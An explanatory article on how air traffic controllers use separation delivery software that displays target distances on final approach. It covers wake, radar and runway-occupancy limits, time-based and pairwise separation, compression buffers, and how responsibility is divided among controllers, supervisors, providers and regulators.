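# Human oversight of automated separation indicators: how air traffic controllers keep final authority when a tool supplies target distances

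## Spacing aircraft on final approach, and why controllers were given a tool

Final approach is the last straight stretch of a flight, when an aircraft descends in line with the runway. At a busy airport several aircraft fly this line at once, and air traffic controllers decide how much room to leave between them. If they leave too little, an aircraft may fly into the turbulent air behind the one ahead, or reach the runway before the previous one has cleared it. Leaving too much room reduces the number of landings each hour and keeps other aircraft circling in holding patterns, burning fuel. Since 2015 a few airports have given their controllers a separation delivery tool, software that calculates the required distance for each pair of arrivals and marks it on the radar screen with a target distance indicator (the indicator). Controllers still issue every instruction to the pilots.

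### The controllers' job

Arrivals reach an airport from several directions, and approach controllers merge them into one stream for each runway, mostly by radioing each pilot a heading, a height to descend to and a speed to hold. The intermediate approach controller takes the aircraft first and, with a supervisor, decides the arrival sequence, or landing order. The final approach controller then turns each aircraft onto the line to the runway. The timing of that turn sets the initial gap behind the aircraft ahead. Afterwards the controller can make small adjustments to the gap with speed instructions or, if the gap is badly wrong, take the aircraft out of the stream. Before landing, the crew switch to the frequency of the tower runway controller, who clears them to land and watches the gap until the leading aircraft crosses the runway threshold, the start of the landing surface.

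Speeds vary considerably on final approach. Aircraft typically join it at 160 to 220 knots, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ.02-01-04 SPR-INTEROP/OSED Final Version for V3* (2022), the operating description that European industry and research bodies wrote for these tools. Aircraft then hold 160 to 180 knots until the deceleration fix, 4 to 6 nautical miles (7 to 11 kilometres) from the runway. From there, each crew slows to its own landing speed, which ranges from under 100 knots for some light aircraft to over 160 for some heavy ones.

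### Three limits, and a gap that shrinks

The minimum distance between two arriving aircraft depends on wake turbulence, the quality of the radar picture and how long the leading aircraft stays on the runway. Whichever factor requires the most distance sets the minimum for that pair.

An aircraft's wings leave two spinning columns of air behind them. Heavier aircraft leave stronger ones, which can roll a smaller aircraft that flies into them. For decades the rules have therefore sorted aircraft into categories by maximum take-off weight. In the scheme of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, a heavy aircraft weighs 136 tonnes or more, a light one 7 tonnes or less, and a medium one anything in between. The Airbus A380 has a row of its own. The wake minimum, in nautical miles, depends on which aircraft leads and which follows:

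| Leading aircraft | Heavy follows | Medium follows | Light follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A380 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Heavy | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Medium | none | none | 5 |

Where the table has no wake minimum, the radar minimum applies, which is meant to prevent collisions and is usually 3 nautical miles. In *Runway Throughput Enhancement Solutions*, a 2025 presentation for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, Cappellazzo quotes some of ICAO's conditions for reducing it to 2.5 nautical miles. The surveillance picture must refresh at least every five seconds, braking on the runway must be good, and landing aircraft must spend no more than 50 seconds on the runway on average.

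The time an aircraft spends on the runway can also limit spacing, because the follower cannot land while the leader is still rolling out or turning off, even if the wake is weak and the radar is precise. The ICAO scheme sets no wake minimum for one A380 following another, but the first takes so long to leave the runway that *Validation of the Time Based Separation concept at London Heathrow Airport* (Morris, Peters and Choroba, 2013) proposed 90 seconds between them.

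The gap a controller sets between two aircraft shrinks on final approach, because the one in front slows down to land first. Controllers call this compression. Cappellazzo gives the example of an Airbus A340 followed by a smaller A319, both flying at 160 knots. When the A340 has slowed to 135 knots, the A319 is still flying at 160, so the gap shrinks by about 0.4 nautical miles a minute. Compression is fairly predictable up to the deceleration fix, because all the aircraft follow the same published speeds. Beyond the fix, as the SESAR Joint Undertaking points out, the gap changes by a different amount for each pair of aircraft types, and the wind alters it again. Controllers also have the least time left to correct the gap at this stage.

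### Working from memory

Before controllers had the tools, they applied these limits using a memorised table and their own judgement, and at many airports they still do. The distances in the ICAO table are whole miles because controllers had to remember them and apply them without help. The table gave only the minimum, so controllers relied on experience to decide how much to add for compression, given the pair of aircraft and the wind.

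Such a short table keeps most pairs of aircraft farther apart than they need to be, because one distance for a whole category has to protect the most vulnerable follower from the leader with the strongest wake. Under the ICAO scheme, an Airbus A320, a medium aircraft, stays 5 nautical miles behind any heavy one. In the newer pair-by-pair figures that Cappellazzo reproduces, the same A320 needs 4 nautical miles behind a Boeing 747-400 and 2.5 behind a Boeing 767.

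Controllers who spaced aircraft by judgement also left some landing capacity unused. In *An Analysis of Landing Rates and Separations*, NASA researchers Ballin and Erzberger (1996) used live radar data from Dallas/Fort Worth to estimate how many landing opportunities went unused during rush periods. They saw a large potential for more accurate and consistent spacing. Their data came from a single airport, and their aim was to find out what automation might gain, so the result is weak evidence about controllers in general. Controllers are right to leave a margin when they cannot know exactly how far a gap will shrink, but the margins add up over a busy hour. Increasing the average time between landings from 90 to 100 seconds reduces the landing rate from 40 to 36 an hour.

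### What a headwind does to a fixed distance

At Heathrow, wind made fixed separation distances a serious problem. Two aircraft 4 nautical miles apart are 90 seconds apart at a ground speed of 160 knots. If a stronger headwind slows both to 140 knots, the same distance takes about 103 seconds to fly. The gap looks the same on the radar screen and still satisfies the rule, but fewer aircraft can land each hour.

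Morris and colleagues calculated that, compared with light wind, the time between aircraft grows by 6.7 per cent in a 15-knot headwind, 14.3 per cent at 25 knots and 23.1 per cent at 35. Heathrow landed around 40 aircraft an hour in light wind, and a 20-knot headwind reduced that by up to four. Headwinds of 15 to 25 knots are frequent there at approach heights. The loss matters most in the early morning, because an aircraft that lands late on its first trip tends to run late for the rest of the day.

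The remedy was time-based separation, which keeps the time between aircraft constant and lets the distance shrink as the headwind rises. EUROCONTROL and NATS, the company that runs air traffic control for Heathrow's arrivals, had worked on the idea since 2001. A controller can remember a fixed distance such as four miles but cannot recalculate it for every pair of aircraft as the wind shifts, so the concept depended from the start on software to calculate the distance and show it on the screen.

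### From NASA's advisories to Heathrow's indicator

*Controller Support Tools for Schedule-Based Terminal-Area Operations* (Kupfer, Callantine and colleagues, 2011) traces computer help for approach controllers to the early 1980s, when the German aerospace agency developed COMPAS, which showed controllers a timeline of arrivals. NASA followed in 1989 with a concept for building a runway schedule and helping controllers keep to it.

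In the 1990s NASA tested its Final Approach Spacing Tool on live traffic. The "passive" version proposed a place in the landing order and a runway for each aircraft. Its operational assessment took place at Dallas/Fort Worth in 1996 (Lee and Sanford, 1998). Davis, Sanford and colleagues (1997) report in *Operational Test Results of the Passive Final Approach Spacing Tool* that controllers used it through more than twenty-five rush periods. Controllers could reject its choice of runway. According to Davis (1997), they followed its advice closely, and capacity rose. An "active" version also computed headings and speeds for controllers to issue, but how and when to present them proved difficult to work out.

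American controllers also received a more modest aid on their radar screens, a cone that extends ahead of an aircraft by the required wake distance. It shows the distance without recommending any action, and the controller works out how to achieve it. Heathrow's indicator does much the same, except that its distance changes with the wind.

NATS dates the Heathrow project to 2003, when it studied the causes of delay there with the airport and British Airways. Laser measurements of wakes began in 2007 and eventually covered more than 150,000 flights. NATS concluded from these measurements that the distances between aircraft could safely shrink in proportion to the headwind, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority became the first regulator to permit the practice. The tool went live on 24 March 2015.

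Morris and colleagues described a design in which the indicator marked the required separation and the final approach controller still judged how much to add for compression. In 2018, NATS automated part of that judgement by adding an allowance for compression to the software. It also added spacing for the time aircraft spend on the runway and a European scheme of six wake categories.

In December 2024 Heathrow switched to pairwise separation, which sets a wake minimum for each pair of aircraft types. NATS's *Mind the gap* (2024) announced it as a world first. There are about 10,000 possible combinations, according to NATS's *Pairwise Separation*, a page from May 2026. Landings in the morning peak rose modestly, from 39.3 to 40.6 an hour, according to NATS's *From Pairwise to Curved Approach* (2025). When there were six categories, controllers could compare the indicator with a table they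 knew by heart, but the SESAR Joint Undertaking says that nobody can memorise the pairwise minima and that an airport applying the full scheme will need a tool.

### Where controllers use such tools

Other airports have followed slowly. Toronto Pearson was the first outside Britain to adopt the Heathrow tool, which NAV CANADA (2022), Canada's air navigation provider, presented as a way to keep up the landing rate in strong headwinds. Amsterdam Schiphol went live in January 2023, according to NATS (2025). The European ATM Master Plan, the programme for modernising air traffic management, had aimed for time-based separation to be fully operational by the end of that year. Two years later, Cappellazzo listed only Heathrow, Schiphol and Gatwick as users in Europe. The same list included airports with plans or an interest: Vienna, Copenhagen, Dublin, Stockholm, Zagreb, Barcelona, Istanbul, Zurich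 and Paris Charles de Gaulle.

With Toronto, four airports are known to use a time-based tool, though the number may have grown during 2026. ICAO removed one possible obstacle in November 2024, when it published time-based separations in its own procedures. The count excludes simpler indicators, such as the American cones, that mark a fixed distance and don't adjust for wind. Cappellazzo notes that suppliers of air traffic control systems are starting to offer similar functions.

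The tool's developers present it as a small change for controllers. On their Intelligent Approach site, they assure airports that controllers turn aircraft onto final approach with the same techniques and speeds as before. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, writing about Schiphol, describes the controller's role as lining up each arrival as close to the marker as possible. Morris and colleagues make the final approach controller responsible for delivering the separation, and they require both that controller and the tower controller to act if the gap closes too far. The final approach controller is therefore responsible for a distance that the software supplies, which raises the question of what the controller still decides.

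## How the tool calculates the target distance

The tool calculates two distances for every pair of arriving aircraft. The final target distance (FTD) is the gap the pair must have when the leading aircraft reaches the delivery point, normally the runway threshold. The initial target distance (ITD) is the larger gap the pair needs earlier, when the leader reaches the deceleration fix and starts slowing to land. Controllers measure both in nautical miles, or "miles" for short.

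According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's 2022 operational description, the tool identifies the pairs of aircraft, collects every limit that applies to each pair, converts any limit in seconds to a distance, and takes the largest as the final target distance (FTD). It then adds the expected compression to get the initial target distance (ITD). Airports can carry out several of these steps differently, and their choices affect how much the controller still has to judge.

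### The inputs

The tool first needs the landing order to identify the leader and follower in each pair. Controllers who use electronic flight strips (on-screen labels for each flight) already keep them in landing order, so the tool can read the order from the strips. Many European airports still used paper strips in 2022. Many also had an arrival manager (planning software that proposes a landing order), but controllers do not always follow its proposal, and somebody then has to enter each change by hand. Software can also infer the order from the aircraft's positions. This adds no work for the controllers, but the software may predict the order only a short time ahead, so the indicators appear later. Whatever the source, the SESAR Joint Undertaking requires the tool to use the controllers' planned order, because controllers do not want software to dictate it.

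The tool also receives each aircraft's callsign, type, wake category, position and altitude. The type determines the wake minimum and may also determine the speed profile that the tool assumes.

Wind data must cover the approach path as well as the runway, because the wind can differ considerably between the two. An airport can measure the wind at several heights with a ground instrument, derive it from the airspeed and ground speed of aircraft already on the approach, forecast it, or combine these methods. The tool needs the wind forecast for the few minutes when the following aircraft will fly the relevant stretch of the approach.

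The remaining inputs are the radar minimum, the time the leading aircraft will spend on the runway, and any extra gap controllers have requested, such as room for a runway inspection or for one or two departures between arrivals. The tool can hold a separate runway time for each combination of aircraft type and airline, because airlines differ in the runway exits they commonly use. EUROCONTROL's *Optimized ROT spacing on Approach* describes ROCAT, a scheme of runway occupancy minima. Cappellazzo estimates ROCAT could raise the landing rate by 5 to 10 per cent or more at some airports, depending on the traffic.

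The SESAR Joint Undertaking's technical specification for the tool, *SESAR Solution PJ.02-01-04 TS IRS for V3 Final Version* (2022), lists the data used to calculate each distance. The FTD depends on the follower's speed profile but not the leader's, because it describes the moment when the leader has arrived and only the follower still has distance to fly. The ITD depends on both profiles because it accounts for how quickly one aircraft catches up with the other.

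### Turning seconds into miles

The times in time-based separation come from the older table of distances. Engineers work out how long an aircraft takes to fly each minimum distance in light wind, and the tool then holds that time constant. Morris and colleagues used a steady 160 knots for Heathrow, or 22.5 seconds a mile, so a 5-mile minimum became 113 seconds. In operation the tool does the reverse and calculates how far an aircraft will travel in 113 seconds in the current wind. They give these results:

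| Headwind | Ground speed | Distance in 90 seconds | Distance in 113 seconds | Distance in 135 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 knots | 160 knots | 4.0 miles | 5.0 miles | 6.0 miles |
| 15 knots | 150 knots | 3.8 miles | 4.7 miles | 5.6 miles |
| 25 knots | 140 knots | 3.5 miles | 4.4 miles | 5.3 miles |

The ground speed in the first row is 160 knots rather than 155 because an airspeed indicator reads slightly low in thinner air, which roughly cancels the effect of a 5-knot headwind. In a light tailwind, the target distance is larger than the old minimum. Morris and colleagues chose a headwind of at least 5 knots as the reference to give aircraft a little more room in calm air and tailwinds, when pilots most often report wake encounters.

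Each airport chooses its own reference speed profile, and the choice changes the separation times. The Heathrow figures apply to a point 4 miles from the runway, which aircraft reach at 160 knots. For airports in general, Morris and colleagues proposed a profile that extends to the threshold, with aircraft slowing to 150 knots by 5 miles out. With that profile, the same 5-mile minimum becomes 122 seconds.

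Few aircraft fly exactly at the reference speed. Morris and colleagues argue that the tool can tolerate this because it uses the same speed profile to set the target time and to convert it back into a distance. An aircraft slower than the profile takes longer than the target time, but it also took longer when the minimum was a fixed distance. A rough calculation supports their argument. An aircraft with an airspeed of 150 knots needs 124 seconds to cover 5 miles in a 5-knot headwind. In a 30-knot headwind, a tool using a reference airspeed of 160 knots would shorten the distance to 4.2 miles, which the 150-knot aircraft would cover in 126 seconds. The method therefore keeps the spread of times about the same as in light wind. An unusually fast aircraft still gets less time than the table specifies, as it did under the fixed minimum.

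The second method uses recorded speeds. Analysts take past tracks for each aircraft type, sort them by wind, and work out how long the type takes to fly each segment of the approach. The tool can then use these times to find the distance that takes the required number of seconds to fly. Recorded profiles capture how aircraft actually slow down, and the spread in the records shows how far off a prediction may be. However, the method needs a lot of local data, which is scarce for rare aircraft types or unusual winds.

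### The largest limit becomes the FTD

Once every limit is a distance, the rule is short:

FTD = the largest of the wake minimum, the radar minimum, the runway occupancy spacing and any requested gap

This example uses illustrative figures, not those of a particular airport, and ignores the small correction for thin air. Suppose the wake minimum for a pair is 5 miles. At a ground speed of 155 knots (160 knots of airspeed less a 5-knot headwind), an aircraft covers 5 miles in 116 seconds, so the reference time is 116 seconds. Today the headwind is 30 knots. At the same airspeed, the follower's ground speed is 130 knots, and it covers 4.2 miles in that time. The radar minimum is 3 miles, and the leader needs 60 seconds on the runway.

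| Limit | As set | As a distance at 130 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Wake minimum | 116 seconds | 4.2 miles |
| Radar minimum | 3 miles | 3.0 miles |
| Runway occupancy | 60 seconds | 2.2 miles |

The FTD is therefore 4.2 miles. With a fixed minimum of 5 miles, the follower would have been 138 seconds behind, so the tool saves 22 seconds on this pair. If a controller requests a 6-mile gap to let an aircraft take off, the FTD becomes 6 miles and the wind no longer affects it.

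### New wake minima, same calculation

Pairwise separation replaces the table of wake minima but doesn't change the other steps. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's 2022 version is a 103-by-103 grid of aircraft types. The researchers derived each value from how the leader's wake decays and how well the follower resists it, given its approach speed and wing shape. If either aircraft is missing from the grid, the tool uses a 20-category table that covers more than 9,000 types.

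Suppose an Airbus A320 follows a Boeing 747-400 in the example. Their 4-mile pairwise minimum takes 93 seconds to fly at the reference speed. In the 30-knot headwind, the A320 covers 3.4 miles in that time, so the FTD falls from 4.2 miles to 3.4. With a Boeing 767 in front, the 2.5-mile pairwise minimum shrinks to 2.1 miles in the wind, but the FTD falls only to 3 miles because the radar minimum is now the largest limit. Researchers have worked on reducing the radar minimum to 2 miles. With that minimum, the FTD in this example would be 2.2 miles, the runway occupancy spacing.

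Another change to the table makes the minimum depend on the wind across the approach path, which can carry a wake out of the follower's way. The SESAR researchers used laser measurements to find how long 99 per cent of wakes took to drift clear by a set margin. In a 9-knot crosswind, an A320 behind a 747-400 would need 63 seconds, compared with 93 in the pairwise example. A second version relies on strong wind from any direction to break up the wake sooner, but it had no agreed minima in 2022.

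Crosswind minima pose a timing problem because the controller typically receives the distance ten minutes before the leader lands, and the wind may drop in the meantime. The SESAR Joint Undertaking therefore proposes switching to the smaller minima only after the crosswind has stayed above a set level for some time. The airport would switch back when the wind fell below a second level, no higher than the first, or when the latest measurements pointed to such a fall. Some pairs would already be at the reduced spacing, and each airport has to decide how often it can accept that.

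In *Dynamic Pairwise Wake Vortex Separations for Arrivals Using Predictive Machine Learning Models* (2022), Frigerio, De Visscher and colleagues argue that fixed minima are larger than necessary in some weather, and they describe minima that are set for each pair of aircraft and change with the conditions. The tool would still treat the resulting minimum as one limit among several.

### Adding compression to get the ITD

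The ITD is the distance that the controller has to set up so that the FTD still exists when the leader reaches the threshold:

ITD = FTD + compression + buffer

Compression here is how much farther the follower flies than the leader while the leader travels from the deceleration fix to the threshold.

In the example, the deceleration fix is 4 miles from the runway and the FTD is 4.2 miles. The leader slows down and covers those 4 miles in 137 seconds, at an average ground speed of 105 knots. The follower holds 130 knots and covers 4.95 miles in the same time, so the compression is 0.95 miles. Without a buffer, the ITD is 5.15 miles, or 5.2 rounded up to a tenth of a mile.

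The follower can hold its speed throughout because it is still 4.2 miles from the runway, and has not reached the fix, when the leader lands. In a closer pair, the follower also starts to slow before the leader lands. If the FTD were 3 miles and both aircraft slowed in the same way, the compression would be about 0.7 miles. The tool therefore cannot add one standard allowance to every FTD, even for two aircraft of the same type.

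With some combinations of speed and wind, the gap may grow instead of shrinking. If the calculation then gives an ITD below the FTD, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's specification requires the tool to raise the ITD to equal the FTD, so the controller never sees an initial target smaller than the minimum.

Compression varies considerably. *The current practice of separation delivery at major European airports* (van Baren, Chalon-Morgan and Treve, 2015) analysed about 50,000 busy-period flights at five airports, recorded in 2012 and 2013. Between 10 miles and half a mile from the runway, the average gap shrank by about a mile, and roughly half of that happened after the leader passed the 4-mile point. The average reduction at each airport ranged from 0.9 to 1.7 miles.

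The aircraft types also affected how much the gap shrank. The gap between two Boeing 747-400s shrank by 0.7 miles on average, while the gap between an A320 and a Dash 8 turboprop shrank by 1.7 miles, whichever was in front. Aircraft of the same type can also differ in landing speed by 20 knots either way, partly because their weights differ, and controllers usually do not know what speed a particular crew will choose.

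An error in the leader's speed has a large effect on the ITD. In the example, a leader that averages 95 knots over the last 4 miles instead of 105 produces 1.5 miles of compression, while one that averages 115 knots produces 0.5 miles. The ITD can therefore be off by half a mile even when the tool has the correct aircraft type and wind.

### How much buffer to add

The SESAR Joint Undertaking allows a buffer in the ITD for errors in the predicted speed or wind, and another in the FTD if the airport's safety case requires it. A larger buffer makes it less likely that a pair of aircraft will end up too close, but it also moves every other pair farther apart than necessary.

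In *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance*, De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues start from the error rate that the airport can accept. The air traffic service provider proposes this rate and agrees it with the regulator, guided partly by how often aircraft at that airport come too close today. De Petris and colleagues reject a target of zero as unrealistic, because the buffers would be far too large and controllers' own margins already provide some protection. If the provider accepts an error in 2 per cent of cases, the buffer must be large enough to cover the shortfall in the other 98 per cent.

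Suppose compression in the example averages 0.95 miles and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 miles. A 2 per cent error rate then requires a buffer of about 0.4 miles, which raises the ITD to about 5.6 miles. Reducing the rate to one in a thousand would require about 0.6 miles. At 130 knots, an aircraft takes 11 seconds to fly 0.4 miles, so the buffer uses up half of the 22 seconds that the wind calculation saved. Better speed predictions would allow a smaller buffer, and developers have started to use machine learning to make them.

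A buffer that is too small in 2 per cent of all cases might be too small in 10 per cent of cases for one aircraft type or one kind of wind. De Petris and colleagues therefore want the error rate to stay roughly the same across different conditions. When there is too little data to confirm that, they switch to a more cautious rule. The SESAR Joint Undertaking recommends that each airport base its buffers on a large set of its own data and then adjust them in live trials.

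van Baren and colleagues measured the margins that controllers left when they worked without a tool. The average gap was 1.7 miles above the minimum at 10 miles from the runway, 1.1 miles above it at 4 miles, and 0.5 miles above it just before landing. The standard deviation of that last figure was also about 0.5 miles, so some pairs finished below the minimum. That does not necessarily mean that controllers had made a mistake. Pilots or tower controllers may have been keeping the aircraft apart by eye, which the data could not show, and some of the larger gaps may have left room for departures. The authors concluded that airports could gain from better prediction of compression as well as from smaller minima.

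Controllers need to know how much margin the ITD already contains. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, they may be able to bring the following aircraft right up to the mark if the margin is generous, but have to keep it some way behind the mark if the calculation is tighter. A controller who does not know which kind of ITD is on the screen could add a second margin or rely on one that the ITD doesn't include.

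### Why the target has to stop changing

Recalculating both distances every time new wind data arrive would keep them accurate, but the controller's target would keep changing. If the ITD grew by half a mile after the turn onto final approach, a well-spaced aircraft would become too close. Frequent changes would also add to the controller's workload and make the traffic harder to follow.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking therefore requires the FTD and ITD to stay fixed once controllers need a stable indicator. Before that point, each airport can decide whether to let them change with the wind. After it, the mark still moves along the screen behind the leader, but its distance from the leader stays the same.

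The forecast may go out of date after the tool fixes the target distance. In the example, suppose the headwind drops from 30 knots to 20 after the tool has fixed the FTD at 4.2 miles. The follower now covers that distance in 108 seconds instead of 116. Fixing the target early gives controllers more time to work with it but relies on an older forecast, which is another reason for a buffer. Alerts can warn when the actual wind differs greatly from the forecast.

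When the landing order changes, the old distance belongs to the wrong pair. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's specification requires the tool to recalculate at its next update if either aircraft in a pair changes. This also applies when an aircraft abandons its landing and leaves the sequence. Controllers who have changed the order themselves will expect the marks to move.

### Compression before the deceleration fix

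The ITD covers only the compression after the leader reaches the deceleration fix. The gap can also shrink before then, particularly when the wind changes with height. If the follower is higher and has less headwind than the leader, it will close on the leader even when both fly at the same airspeed.

The SESAR project tested difficult winds of this kind in a real-time simulation, with working controllers handling simulated traffic at normal speed. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that the controllers had to allow for the early compression themselves. They were told to leave extra room behind the ITD as the follower joined the approach, so that the gap would shrink to the right size by the time the leader reached the fix.

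The extra room can be substantial. In the example, suppose the controller sets the gap when the leader is 10 miles from the runway. The leader flies the 6 miles to the fix at 130 knots, which takes 166 seconds. If the follower has 10 knots less headwind during that time, it gains almost half a mile on the leader. If the controller placed it exactly on the 5.2-mile mark, it will be about 4.7 miles behind the leader at the fix and about 3.8 miles behind at the threshold, below the FTD of 4.2 miles.

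The measurements by van Baren and colleagues suggest that early compression is common, since about half the shrinkage occurred before the leader was 4 miles out. Controllers can predict much of this compression from the published speeds, but unusual winds are harder to judge by eye, and controllers without a tool sometimes ask crews about the wind higher up.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking suggests that the tool could either adjust the position of the ITD mark farther up the approach, before the follower reaches it, or include a larger buffer. The larger buffer is simpler, but because it is fixed, it would also apply on days when the early compression is small. In 2022 the Joint Undertaking left the choice to each airport.

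## Who decides and who is responsible

Other people make most of the decisions behind a target distance before it appears on the radar screen. ICAO and national regulators set the separation minima, the air traffic service provider chooses the speed profiles and buffers, and two supervisors agree how the tool should run that day. The controller decides what to tell the pilots and has to act if the gap between aircraft becomes too small.

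### Who makes each decision

The SESAR Joint Undertaking describes how the tool adds to each existing job:

| Role | Existing job | Added with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tower supervisor | Decides the arrival rate and staffing, and proposes which runways to use | Agrees the operating mode with the approach supervisor and keeps the tower's runway and spacing settings up to date |
| Approach supervisor | Plans and monitors traffic around the airport | Agrees the operating mode, keeps the same settings up to date for approach control and makes sure crews know the mode |
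| Intermediate and final approach controllers | Bring arrivals safely and efficiently to the runway | Make sure the tool has the right data, use it to set up the gaps and watch that they hold |
| Tower runway controller | Clears aircraft to land and take off | Uses the tool to watch the gaps on final approach and steps in if one becomes too small |
| Flight crew | Hold ultimate responsibility for the safe operation of their flight | Know which mode applies, and report wake turbulence and critical weather |
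| Technicians | Monitor and restore air traffic systems | Do the same for the tool and its wind service |

The operating mode determines which minima the tool uses, for example wake categories with fixed distances, pairwise minima with time-based separation, or the reduced minima for strong crosswinds. Either supervisor can start a change of mode. Individual controllers can ask for a change but do not choose the mode. The two supervisors then agree on the first aircraft to which the new mode applies. That aircraft should not yet have turned onto final approach, so that the approach controller has time to open a larger gap behind it.

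The approach controllers' new duty covers the landing order, the aircraft type, the intended landing speed and, where several runways are in use, the landing runway. Previously, nobody had to update the planning software after a late change to the landing order, because colleagues could see the new order from the aircraft's positions. Now someone must enter the change unless the tool detects it automatically. An error in the aircraft type could also have serious effects, so the SESAR Joint Undertaking suggests that crews confirm their type when they first call, so that the controller can compare it with the type in the system.

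Pilots also influence the spacing. A crew that cannot fly the standard procedure, or will fly at an unusual approach speed, must tell the approach controller, who must allow for it when setting the spacing. Crews may also ask for a larger distance. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects such requests to be rare, because airlines will have briefed their pilots on the reduced separations.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking says controllers "shall remain responsible" for watching for gaps between aircraft that become too small and for acting in time, whatever others have decided. It makes no exception for a gap that is too small because the tool's target distance was wrong.

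Approach and tower controllers share this duty, but they have different ways to correct a gap. A controller normally tries a speed instruction first, then a change of heading or a go-around, in which the crew break off the landing and climb away. The SESAR Joint Undertaking advises against speed instructions within 4 miles of the runway, because crews are then settling at their landing speed. The tower controller takes over a few miles out, and by then a go-around may be the only option.

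### What the law requires

These roles come from a research programme and bind nobody until a provider adopts them under its regulator's supervision. The binding rules come from national or EU law, which builds on ICAO's procedures for air traffic management (Doc 4444). ICAO's *Amendment No. 9 to the Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2020) lists wake minima, reduced separation near an aerodrome and pilots keeping their own separation as separate subjects. According to an ICAO summary, the amendment also introduced seven wake turbulence groups with their own minima.

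States have to act before ICAO's minima take effect in a control room. For one amendment in the same package, ICAO expected states to need one to two years to change their national rules, review and approve the safety material, and monitor the first effects. Providers also have some choice. The SESAR Joint Undertaking notes that an airport may adopt only part of the European six-category scheme, or apply larger minima than those proposed.

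*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017, February 2026 version) sets common EU requirements for air traffic service providers and the authorities that oversee them. A national supervisory authority certifies most providers and must be independent of them, at least in its functions. Its inspectors can demand records, question any member of staff, enter operating sites and carry out audits. They can therefore examine how a provider set its buffers as well as what a controller did on a particular day.

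Britain has its own version of this regulation. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Compliance Matrix UK Regulation (EU) No 2017/373 Annex IX* (2025) shows how oversight works for providers that manage traffic flow. These providers fill in the matrix and send it to the authority with supporting documents.

British controllers must also apply wake minima "throughout the 'final approach' phase of flight", according to a UK instruction quoted in *Application of Wake Turbulence Separation Minima* (VATSIM UK Operations, 2022). VATSIM is a flight-simulation network, so this is second-hand evidence of the rule. The network published the notice because many of its own manuals wrongly ended the duty 4 miles from touchdown, where compression becomes hardest to predict.

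EU lawmakers also once planned to make time-based separation compulsory at some airports. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 716/2014* (2014), providers at named airports were to put it into service and use it fully in daily operations. The European ATM Master Plan gives a target date of 1 January 2024. The regulation describes the tool as "providing guidance to the air traffic controller". It also requires automatic alerts when an aircraft flies at an unexpected speed, comes too close to the one ahead or turns towards the wrong indicator. Under such a mandate, lawmakers and providers decide whether to use the tool, while controllers still decide how to handle each pair of aircraft.

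The duty never took effect in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/116* (2021) repealed the 2014 regulation almost three years before that date and does not require time-based separation. In the preamble, the Commission explains that the earlier project was less effective because some of its functions were less ready than others. The new list covers functions that are mature, benefit from a coordinated introduction and can be introduced by providers by the end of 2027. The Commission may have left out time-based separation because an airport can adopt it without waiting for others, but it gives no specific reason in the preamble.

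Britain kept its own version of the 2014 regulation after leaving the EU. As amended in March 2022, it required time-based separation at Heathrow, Gatwick and Manchester from 1 January 2025. Cappellazzo's list of European users later in 2025 included Heathrow and Gatwick but not Manchester.

Other rules were still being prepared when these plans appeared. The European ATM Master Plan lists a task for the EU Aviation Safety Agency to write provisions for time-based separation that match the European wake categories. In 2025, EUROCONTROL was also in contact with ICAO about a draft amendment on runway occupancy spacing, which could add that limit to Doc 4444.

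### When a controller follows a wrong target

If a controller places an aircraft exactly on the mark and the gap is still smaller than the wake minimum, several parties might have to explain the error, judging by the roles the SESAR Joint Undertaking describes. If the controllers changed the landing order without updating it in the tool, they failed in their duty to keep the tool's data correct. If the tool was still using dry-runway spacing after heavy rain, the supervisors should have changed the setting. If the stored table of minima contained an error or the buffer was always too small, the provider and the authority that reviewed its safety case might have to answer for it. The controller would still have to explain any failure to act once the gap was visibly closing.

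A controller can be responsible for a gap without being blamed for every error in it. EU Regulation 376/2014, on the reporting of safety occurrences, defines a "just culture" in which front-line staff are not punished for actions or decisions that match their experience and training, but can be punished for gross negligence and wilful violations. Employers may not penalise staff because of what an occurrence report reveals, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. States may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learn of only through such a report, but national criminal law takes precedence.

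By that standard, a controller who followed a plausible target as trained should normally have protection, while one who knowingly ignored repeated warnings might not. Difficult cases would fall in between, such as a controller who had a vague sense that the gap looked tight but trusted the mark anyway. An investigator would have to ask whether a reasonable controller with the same training, display and workload could have recognised the error. The more a controller depends on the tool to know the right distance, the harder it is to show that they should have noticed a wrong one.

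National law, not these protections, determines who pays compensation after an accident. A court may find that the provider, an airline or a manufacturer shares the liability.

### Adding room and taking it away

Controllers have much more freedom to exceed a target distance than to go below it, because a larger gap never breaches the separation minimum. A controller can add room because a crew has asked for it, the wind looks difficult or something about the target seems wrong. Larger gaps reduce runway capacity, so the tower supervisor, who decides the arrival rate, would soon question a controller who added room between every pair of arrivals.

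How far a controller may go below the target depends on which limit set it. The SESAR Joint Undertaking describes two situations in which visual separation replaces the normal radar spacing. If the crew make a visual approach, they become responsible for judging the gap. If tower controllers can keep the aircraft apart by eye, they may use reduced separation, but only for pairs that have no wake minimum. Together with the way the tool chooses the largest limit, these rules give the following options:

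| Limit that sets the final target | When the follower may come closer |
|---|---|
| Wake minimum | The crew make a visual approach and take over the spacing |
| Radar minimum | The crew take over the spacing, or the tower controller separates the pair by eye and no wake minimum applies |
| Runway occupancy | The leader leaves the runway sooner than expected, and the wake and radar minima still hold |
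| Requested gap | Nobody needs the gap any more, and all the other limits still hold |

An aircraft that crosses the initial target distance (ITD) mark may later break a separation minimum, but it has not necessarily done so yet. The SESAR Joint Undertaking leaves each airport to decide what the controller should do at that point, because the right response depends on how much margin the airport's ITD contains.

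Tower controllers in SESAR's real-time simulations similarly distinguished between limits. When the radar minimum had set the target, they would let the arriving aircraft come slightly closer, provided they could see it and the aircraft ahead had left the runway. They would accept no shortfall when the target came from a wake minimum. This fits the rules on visual separation, because a controller can see that two aircraft will not collide but usually cannot see a wake.

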